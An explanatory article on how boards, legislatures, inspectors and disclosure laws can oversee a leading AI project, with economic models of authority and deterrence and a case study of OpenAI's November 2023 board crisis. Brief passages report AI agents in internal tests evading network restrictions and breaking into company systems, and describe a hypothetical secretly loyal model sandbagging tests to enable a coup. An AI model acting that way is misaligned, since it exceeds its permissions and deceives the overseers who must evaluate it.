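# Institutional oversight of a leading AI project

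## What does it mean to oversee a leading AI project?

Institutional oversight of an AI project is the work of bodies outside its management that have a duty to watch it and some means of correcting it. These overseers include company boards, legislatures, government agencies and outside inspectors. Most writing on the subject assumes an industry with several strong competitors. It is harder to oversee a leading project, which is a company or government programme whose AI is so far ahead that rivals no longer restrain it much.

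No developer holds such a lead in December 2026, at least among public models. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped a widely used index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls the two strongest companies "neck and neck". Imitators are also close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best model whose parameters anyone can download matched a level that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier.

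These figures leave out what companies have not released. They also measure the gap in days, so if the pace of development doubles, a lag of 93 days represents twice as much progress. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was building its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A lead that looks modest in days could therefore become a large one even if no rival slows down.

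### How a lead weakens outside restraint

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives several reasons why frontier AI development could become concentrated in fewer projects. Development has very high upfront costs and low costs for each extra customer, conditions that usually produce a natural monopoly. The first project to automate AI research might outpace competitors that still depend on human researchers. A government might also merge projects for security or to pool computing power. A leading project could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

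Competition normally subjects an AI developer to scrutiny, because its rivals employ people who can recognise malpractice and have a reason to expose it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists losing this scrutiny among the main drawbacks of merging all projects into one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) A company competing for customers must also sell its good systems fairly soon and fairly widely, and persuade buyers that those systems serve their interests. A project with no comparable rival loses little by keeping its best system to itself.

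While others can imitate a leading system within months, no ability stays exclusive for long, and outsiders can use a comparable system to check the leader's claims. With a large lead, auditors would be working with weaker AI than the project they audit. Forethought warns that they could then miss hidden behaviour that the project's leaders had deliberately put into a model. The project's employees also restrain it, since they can object, resign or talk to outsiders, but fewer will be in a position to do so as AI takes over the research.

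A single project could reproduce some of this through rules. For example, it could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Forethought takes such arrangements seriously but notes that they would be easier to reverse, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

Competition can also weaken safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when one laboratory lowers its safety standards, the market gives others a reason to follow. A comfortable lead relieves that pressure, but a leader with time to be careful may still choose not to be, and fewer outsiders would be able to tell.

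### What overseers are there to prevent

The most obvious danger is reckless development, which means training or releasing a system before anyone understands it well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back. Developers can be reckless without bad intent. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

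Concealment makes every other danger worse. A project's leaders might hide how capable their internal systems are, or play down a warning that would delay a release. Forethought describes an extreme case in which a few people have a secretly loyal model underperform on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

The remaining danger is that a few people use the system to gain power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces those people, rulers will no longer need their cooperation. Forethought argues that heads of state, military officials or company executives could then stage a coup with little human support, even in an established democracy. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack, which was well beyond the systems available when its report appeared in April 2025.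 AI has since improved considerably in several of those fields.

### Four kinds of overseer

Overseers fall into four groups by how they work:

- A board of directors, or a trust that chooses directors, can replace the people who run a company.
- A legislature writes binding rules and controls public money, while an agency applies the rules and penalises those who break them.
- Inspectors go inside the project, examine its systems and records, and report what they find.
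- A disclosure law obliges a developer to publish or report facts about its risks, so that outsiders can act on them.

A disclosure law is a rule rather than an organization, so the overseer is whoever enforces it, with help from whoever reads the disclosures.

These arrangements are new for AI. Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company only in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Five months earlier, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* had rated AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest arrangement it examined, because the companies reported on themselves and nobody outside verified the reports. When OpenAI dissolved its team working on how to control future smarter-than-human AI in 2024, no accountability mechanism was triggered. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework*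 (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust chief, argue that a handful of people who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders now make the decisions about AI. They want Congress to create an expert federal agency and cite railroads and atomic power as precedents.

It also matters who owns the project, because a private project is subject to a state that can act abruptly. The newsletter *AI #173* reports that on a Friday evening in June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The administration cited a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. By Monday, company staff were in Washington trying to get the decision reversed. The shutdown was a sanction but hardly a system of oversight, since it did not rest on any settled procedure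 for testing models or weighing the evidence.

If a government runs the project, the state would be judging a system it built itself, so any check has to come from another part of the state, such as the legislature or the courts. Private and public projects can also be hard to tell apart. Forethought expects any advanced project to work closely with the US government, and the fewer projects there are, the more closely the two sides work together and the less independent each becomes.

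### A test for overseers

Whether an overseer can restrain a leading project depends on four things:

1. Information: it learns what the project is doing while there is still time to change it.
2. Competence: it can judge what the information means.
3. Sanction: it can impose a stop, or a cost that the project would much rather avoid.
4. Survival: it keeps its powers, people and funding after it has used the sanction.

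Information is scarce because the project usually decides what to hand over. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting that, in the company's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The timing of information matters as much as its content. In the OpenAI case, the signs were visible for about two months before anyone understood them, even though people inside the company had full access.

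Of the things oversight requires, a large lead most directly erodes competence. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) observes that developers often know more than their users about how to test a model and which results should cause alarm. Developers have much the same advantage over officials. The speed of AI progress makes oversight harder still. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the political system to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree that needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

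A body with information and competence but no power to impose sanctions can usefully warn and publish, but the project may continue anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish an evaluator, who examines and reports, from a supervisor, who can also halt work. As of October 2026, they had found no AI laboratory that had said who outside the company could halt any of its work. A body with the power to impose sanctions may still not use it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

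An overseer must be able to survive using its authority, and this is the condition that plans for oversight most often leave out. Rosenbacke and colleagues come close to it when they ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. The condition requires more than independence on paper, because an overseer can be independent until it acts and then lose its seat, its budget or its legal basis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. An overseer that expects such an outcome may never act, and its formal right to decide then gives it little real authority.

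Few overseers fail this test in calm times. The harder test comes when the project, its staff, its investors or its government want the check removed or ignored. One motive is financial, since large spending commitments give a project reason to move quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. Governments also change their minds, as when an executive order of 2025 revoked earlier orders that had set federal safety requirements for AI.

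### Where people start from

Some people think a large lead in AI is acceptable if strong institutions oversee the leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would hold a clear lead over every rival project. With rivals far behind, nobody would have much reason to cut corners on safety. But this would concentrate frontier development, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one, so the paper asks for strong scrutiny by Congress and the courts. Amodei, the Anthropic chief, also combines oversight with a lead, but for private companies. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance*, he wants outside testing and a power to block unsafe releases, together with export controls that preserve a strategic lead.

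Others doubt that any check could bind a project whose lead had become decisive. A sanction works only if somebody carries it out, and a project with overwhelming abilities in persuasion, planning and cyberattack might prevent that or not care. In 2024 Forethought asked what, concretely, would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power, and had seen no plan that came close to an answer. Its tentative best guess was that centralisation does more harm than good. The later Forethought report is somewhat more hopeful. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no one person could remove some of them, including government oversight, and that good safeguards may keep the opportunity from arising. Both positions imply that checks have to take hold before the lead becomes decisive.

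A third group worries about the downsides of oversight itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) quotes US Vice President Vance, who told a 2025 summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and records industry warnings that the cost of compliance will drive development to places with looser rules. Anthropic makes a more careful argument in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on risk. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it will not commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry, but the same reasoning applies to any check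 that binds only the most responsible developer.

That objection is strongest when rivals are close, as they are now. A project far ahead can accept some delay, unless it fears a foreign competitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei has said the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. The objection also depends on the leader being responsible, and outsiders have little way of knowing that without the information an overseer would collect.

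## When does a formal power over a project become a real one?

An overseer that knows little about a project usually approves what the project proposes, even if it has every right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built the standard economic model of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and call effective control over decisions "real authority". Their first example of a superior and a subordinate is a company's board and its management.

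In the model, the two sides face several options that all look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would be very damaging, so a blind choice is worse than doing nothing. The overseer learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the managers learn it with probability e. An informed overseer picks its own favourite, which is worth B to it. An uninformed overseer does best to approve whatever informed managers recommend, since their favourite is worth on average a fraction a of B. Before the cost of investigating, the overseer can therefore expect

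E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B.

Suppose the overseer has the legal right to make every decision but is informed only 10% of the time, while the managers are informed 90% of the time. The overseer then uses its own judgement in 10% of cases and follows the managers' recommendation in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, nobody knows enough to act.

Several things lower E, the probability that the superior becomes informed. A superior with too many matters to watch learns less about each, and one who must decide quickly makes only a cursory check. A superior who trusts the subordinate enough may not check at all. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. When several superiors share the benefit of checking, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Managers whose aims clash with the superior's also have a reason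 to withhold information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule them.

A veto is of some use even to an overseer who knows little about the options. If managers can prove facts about an option, the overseer can withhold approval until they have ruled out the most harmful possibility. For example, a board could refuse to release a model until it had seen evidence about one specified danger. But the overseer has to be able to check the proof, which is harder when the project has a large lead.

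The model also implies that close supervision can do a company more harm than good, because people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good options. Aghion and Tirole say this does not apply where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement. In those cases, more checking leads to better behaviour. By that reasoning, a board can police the concealment of test results as tightly as it likes but should second-guess research plans more sparingly.

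### Waiting for an alarm

An overseer can look for problems itself or rely on others to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these two methods police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, a legislature examines some of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Brookings (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as what Congress does when something goes really wrong in the executive branch.

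McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who rely on alarms are not neglecting their duty. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time on conduct that nobody minds, which wins few votes, and they may still miss the violations that matter to voters. Alarms bring in cases that somebody already cares about, and the people complaining do much of the work of finding them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) agree that committees often answer alarms to look good to interest groups and constituents, but add that committees also put considerable resources into monitoring.

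Alarms can work well once somebody responds. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. In *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), how hard an alarm is to sound also affects how much usable information reaches Congress.

Alarm oversight is poorly suited to a leading AI project. It needs outsiders who notice a harm and have a reason to report it. If a company uses its best model only internally, there are no customers to complain and rivals can't test it. That leaves the employees, whose wealth may depend heavily on the company's success. Alarms also tend to come after the damage, which is tolerable for a badly run benefits office but much less so for a system that its developer cannot recall. The most important dangers here therefore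 call for patrols, but legislators have the least political reason to choose that method.

### When the staff can leave together

An overseer that has learned enough to act can still lose, because its subordinates may quit. Aghion and Tirole leave this out of their basic model, where the subordinate has no need to quit because the superior never makes a choice that leaves the subordinate worse off than having no project at all. They note that quitting becomes relevant once the superior's choice can seriously harm the subordinate. Dismissing a popular chief executive could do such harm to much of the staff.

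The economist Albert Hirschman's classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how members of an organisation who dislike its direction can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to argue, and their arguments carry more weight if they could leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a bargain. Leaving causes losses that the organisation's leaders can prevent by changing their policy, and members with a voice in that policy gain a share of the total benefit from avoiding those losses.

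The staff's ability to resign normally restrains a project's managers, because engineers who object to a reckless release can leave. If the staff side with the chief executive, the threat of resignations restrains the board.

A board's real power over a project depends greatly on whether staff can leave as a group. Suppose staying is worth 10 to an employee if everyone else stays, falling steadily to 2 if everyone else leaves, and finding a new job alone is worth 5. This employee will leave only if they expect more than five-eighths of the others to leave. If a rival offers every member of staff a job on terms worth 9, that threshold falls to one-eighth. Staff may then leave even if nobody has grown angrier with the board, because each person only needs to suspect that a few colleagues will accept. A public letter with enough signatures can create that suspicion overnight.

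### The dismissal threshold

The board's side of the problem also comes down to simple arithmetic. Let v be what the board gains if a dismissal sticks, compared with leaving the chief executive in place. Let L be what it loses if the attempt fails and the project breaks up or moves to a rival, and let p be the probability of success. Dismissal is worth attempting if

p × v > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (v + L).

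With v = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75, so the board should act only if it thinks the dismissal has more than a 75% chance of lasting.

Suppose the board first puts p at 0.85. Acting is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30, a gain of 4. Then the rival makes its offer to all staff, and p drops to 0.4. Acting is now worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 30, a loss of 14. The company's charter is unchanged, and no court would dispute the board's right to dismiss the chief executive, but a board that cares about the outcome won't do it. Such an offer quickly changed the position of OpenAI's board in November 2023.

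The offer may also raise L, because a project that moves to a rival continues its work under managers the board has no power over, whereas one that fell apart would at least stop doing whatever worried the board. Once a dismissal has gone wrong, the staff can demand large concessions. Facing a loss of 30, the board would accept any settlement that left it with a smaller loss, including one that required the chief executive's return and its own resignation.

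If dismissal would avert a disaster, so that v is 270, the threshold falls to 0.1, and dismissal is worth attempting even when it is unlikely to succeed. But if the board thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the danger is real, and sees no other gain from dismissal, the expected v is 27 and the threshold rises back to about 0.53. A board with poor information will therefore hesitate even when the danger is real.

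Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. A superior lets the subordinate go ahead and can stop the work later, but only by taking a large loss, so it steps in only when the subordinate's choice would do substantial damage. Their examples include impeaching a president and replacing a company's management through a takeover. In their version the superior knows how large the loss will be and gets its way, whereas a board facing a mass departure may take the loss and still fail, which is why p matters so much.

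Smaller sanctions are easier to use. Suppose that by blocking one release, the board would gain 3 if the decision held and lose 2 if the managers defied it. The board would then expect to gain from blocking the release if the probability of the decision holding were above 0.4, so a board that could not credibly dismiss anyone might still delay a launch.

### Why the threat fails in advance

Most of the benefit of a board's power to dismiss a chief executive comes without the board using it, because a chief executive who fears dismissal behaves better. That fear depends on what the chief executive expects the board to do.

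Suppose the chief executive would gain 5 by rushing out a model against the board's wishes and lose 20 by being removed for good. The board is certain to find out, and p is the probability that a dismissal would be permanent. If p is 0.85, the board will act, and the chief executive's expected loss is 17, more than the gain. If p is 0.4, the board will not act, so the expected loss is zero and rushing the release still gains 5. Making dismissal more painful would not help in the second case, because the chief executive does not expect to be dismissed. Deterrence also disappears abruptly as p falls, with the expected loss dropping from 15.2 at 0.76 to zero at 0.74.

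A chief executive who sees this can prepare for a confrontation long before one occurs. Close ties with a large investor make a rival offer more likely and so lower p. Major contracts that depend on the chief executive staying in charge raise L, and at L = 90 the threshold in the original example would be 0.9. These moves can be ordinary good management, so a board may have no obvious moment to object.

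The argument assumes that the chief executive can predict what the board will do. Directors who might act on principle, whatever their odds of success, deter a chief executive more than directors who weigh those odds, though they will sometimes wreck the project they were meant to protect. A chief executive who doesn't know which kind of board is in place will still be deterred somewhat, until the first confrontation shows which it is.

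### What an inspector has to threaten

Inspection adds the chance of getting caught. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offender as someone who weighs the benefits of an offence against its risks. In Becker's formula the offender keeps the gain even when caught, and pays the penalty out of it. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the condition for deterrence is

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

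If breaking a rule is worth 10 to a company and the chance of detection is one in five, the penalty has to exceed 50 to deter the company. If the authorities can also take back the gain, a penalty above 40 is enough. Taking back the gain is hard in AI, because a company that withdraws a model still keeps what it learned by training it.

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. A paper from NSI (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, and describes deterrence effects as typically weak. In one study it cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. These findings count against catching few offenders and punishing them severely, which a government might be tempted to do because, as Becker noticed, catching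 people is expensive while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Most of this research concerns individuals and ordinary crime. A company with lawyers and a finance department may calculate more carefully, but the penalties it faces are limited by statute or by what it can pay.

Secrecy mainly reduces the chance that a violation is detected. It can also reduce the penalty, because an inspector who is not allowed to publish the evidence cannot turn customers or legislators against the project. And it can increase the gain from the violation, since an advantage lasts longer when rivals do not know about it.

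Speed also affects the chance of detection, the gain from a violation, and the penalty. Suppose an inspector visits on one random day a year, and a violation lasts two months and leaves no trace. The chance of catching it is one in six, so the penalty must be more than six times the gain to deter it. If faster development shortens the violation to one month, the chance halves and the penalty must be more than twelve times the gain. The gain also grows if a few weeks' head start compounds into a lasting lead. A fine that arrives two years later deters less, and by then the project may be strong enough to resist paying it. Inspectors can offset some of these effects by staying on site or requiring logs that the project cannot alter, so that even a short violation leaves a record.

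### When the inspector takes the project's side

Oversight by inspection assumes that an inspector who finds a violation will report it. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) examines an organisation in which a principal relies on a supervisor to observe an agent. The supervisor may find evidence that would hurt the agent, and the agent can pay to keep it hidden. To prevent this, the principal has to make reporting worth more to the supervisor than anything the agent could offer for silence.

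For instance, if a report would cost the project 8 and disguising a side payment uses up a quarter of it, the project can offer the inspector at most 6, so the reward for reporting has to be more than 6. The side payment can be next year's contract or the prospect of a good job instead of cash, and an inspector whom the project chooses and pays knows that both come from the project. As a project grows richer, it can offer more, while a public agency's salaries stay much the same.

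Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a subtler bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking for evidence. No evidence is produced, so nobody can suppress or leak it. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing a frontier model thoroughly is expensive, so whoever sends the inspectors would be unwise to ignore it.

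Tirole argued that a principal can make no use of a supervisor's reports if they are entirely unverifiable. But Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) found in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* that supervision is still worth having if the supervisor and the agent also hide things from each other. An inspector's unsupported opinion of an AI project can therefore be useful, but evidence that a second expert could check protects better against collusion between the inspector and the project.

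### Norms, reputation and disagreement

Real people are less calculating than the ones in these models. Becker's theory includes norms only in a catch-all variable that also covers a person's willingness to break the law. An engineer may obey an inspector simply because inspectors have a right to be obeyed. Staff who regard a board's decision as legitimate may turn down a better-paid job elsewhere, which raises p without any change in the rules. But p may just as easily fall if employees come to see the directors as meddlers who acted without giving a reason.

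Aghion and Tirole sketch a superior who deals with many subordinates in turn and gains a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. A bank regulator can build such a reputation, but a company board may face only one serious confrontation with its chief executive, so it has no earlier cases to point to. The project also has a reputation to protect with customers and recruits, which can restrain it even when its board is powerless.

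The models' largest omission is probably disagreement within a project. They treat each project as a single agent, but real projects include people who distrust their managers. Those people are the most likely to raise an alarm, and they can also keep a mass departure from building. In the earlier example, before the rival's offer, an employee would leave only if they expected more than five-eighths of the others to go. If everyone knows that three-eighths of the staff will stay whatever happens, no one can expect that, so the mass departure never starts. After the offer, seven-eighths of the staff would have to be committed to staying to prevent it.

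## Why did the OpenAI board lose in November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

Much of the story stayed private until Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. They deny his claims. The case went to trial in 2026 and made public text messages and sworn testimony from both sides of the November dispute. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and notes that they are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support its case.

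### What the board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors in exchange for capped returns. The nonprofit's board governed both. Its independent directors held no shares, as OpenAI (2023) stressed when announcing the dismissal, so they had no personal reason to put the company's value ahead of the nonprofit's mission.

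The cap was loose. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a 2019 email, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, that it was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it would constrain anyone much. By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion and built supercomputers for OpenAI. It had no seat on the board, which still chose the chief executive, but the 2019 terms gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

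The board had six members, as Fan and Nguyen recount in a Harvard law journal. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president and board chair Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

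According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of testimony from October 2025, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until several directors had left and the majority of those remaining were not obviously friendly with the chief executive. If Altman and Brockman had voted and Sutskever had sided with them, the vote would have tied three to three, so the board's power to remove Altman depended on one of the company's own employees.

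### How the case against Altman formed

The directors often heard of important events late. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. According to GeekWire, Altman replied that the product was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

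A warning from inside OpenAI prompted the directors to act. Sutskever confided his worries to Toner, and the independent directors asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. Sutskever testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them.

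Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Sutskever named other people who could confirm or deny particular incidents, but he did not speak to them, and as far as he knew neither did the directors. Asked why he had not, he said it had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters in such cases.

Relations on the board were already bad. Altman had tried to have Toner removed after she co-wrote a paper criticising OpenAI's safety practices, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* (2024). Sutskever, who remembered the paper mainly as praise for Anthropic, had once supported her removal too. The independent directors may therefore have suspected that a majority willing to act would not last.

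### From dismissal to reinstatement

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. That night they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. She phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only ten to fifteen minutes before the directors told Altman at noon on Friday. Their public notice said Altman had hindered the board's work by being "not consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. Brockman lost his board seat but was supposed to keep his job. He resigned within hours, as did the research leader Jakub Pachocki and a handful of others. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

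On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers drew up a new subsidiary for OpenAI's staff, ready to register on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking on the staff would cost roughly $25 billion. Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had proposed the merger, that he was very unhappy about it, and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that he could not identify. Under the 2019 terms, a merger would also have needed Microsoft's approval.

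Murati used her new position to try to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). By Sunday night the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They also issued a second statement, saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Murati texted Altman overnight that the directors were convinced of their decision and "don't care if everyone quits".

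By then the staff were organising a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed it, with Murati's name first. Sutskever signed on Monday, and Murati texted Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. The same day, Nadella said that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed, adding that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

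On Tuesday the two sides settled on a new board. Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* (2026) reports that Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he objected because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. The new board initially had three members: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

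The directors did get something in return. Altman came back without a seat on the board and agreed to an investigation of his conduct, though he regained the seat less than four months later. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted either, since Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him too risky a choice.

### The review and the testimony

The new board commissioned the investigation. A committee of Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, according to Taylor's update to *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor, 2023). The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report.

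According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the directors had accurately described their reasons in public and acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the main parties, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Taylor told reporters that the firm had concluded the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster comes to a close* (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

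Taylor and Summers had reason to want the matter closed, because they owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

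Toner and McCauley repeated and expanded their criticisms in 2024. Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that they did not accept the pair's account (quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, 2024). The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the reply missed the point. He said the old board had complained about candour and had never said that an immediate safety problem drove its decision.

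Both former directors repeated that complaint under oath. Toner described a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley said that OpenAI's structure could resist investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

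The most specific allegation came from Murati. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's memo contained what appears to be the same story, about GPT-4 Turbo, but he had heard it from Murati and never asked the lawyer concerned. Both accounts therefore come from Murati, although her testifying under oath gives the allegation more weight.

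Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, but that she had wanted him to stay on (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the dismissal. Although she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, she became one of the main people working for his return.

### Would a better explanation have saved the decision?

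Many observers blamed the board's silence. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public notice, and Murati said she had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. If the other directors assumed the same, that may be why the board had no case ready.

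Murati's behaviour suggests that a fuller explanation might not have been enough. She knew the evidence better than anybody, and she texted Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, yet she still worked to bring him back. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out, and would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could make its decision look legitimate. According to Toner, Murati did not realize that her own support would have made it look legitimate.

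The directors also could not easily publish their evidence. Many of the memo's examples came from Murati's private messages and conversations, so releasing them would have exposed her while she was supposed to be running the company. A decision based on confidential complaints is hard to defend in public unless the people who complained are willing to support it openly. The directors seem not to have secured that commitment before they acted.

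### Inexperience and haste

Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". Nadella called their handling of it "amateur city". The omissions WilmerHale listed also suggest inexperience.

Most of those omissions followed from the need for secrecy. If the directors had warned Microsoft or interviewed a dozen employees, Altman would probably have heard about it and had time to organise. A more experienced board would have faced the same problem, but it might have used its time better, for example by finding an interim chief executive who fully supported the decision. Murati, the first interim chief executive, had less than a day to prepare, and the board had replaced her by Sunday.

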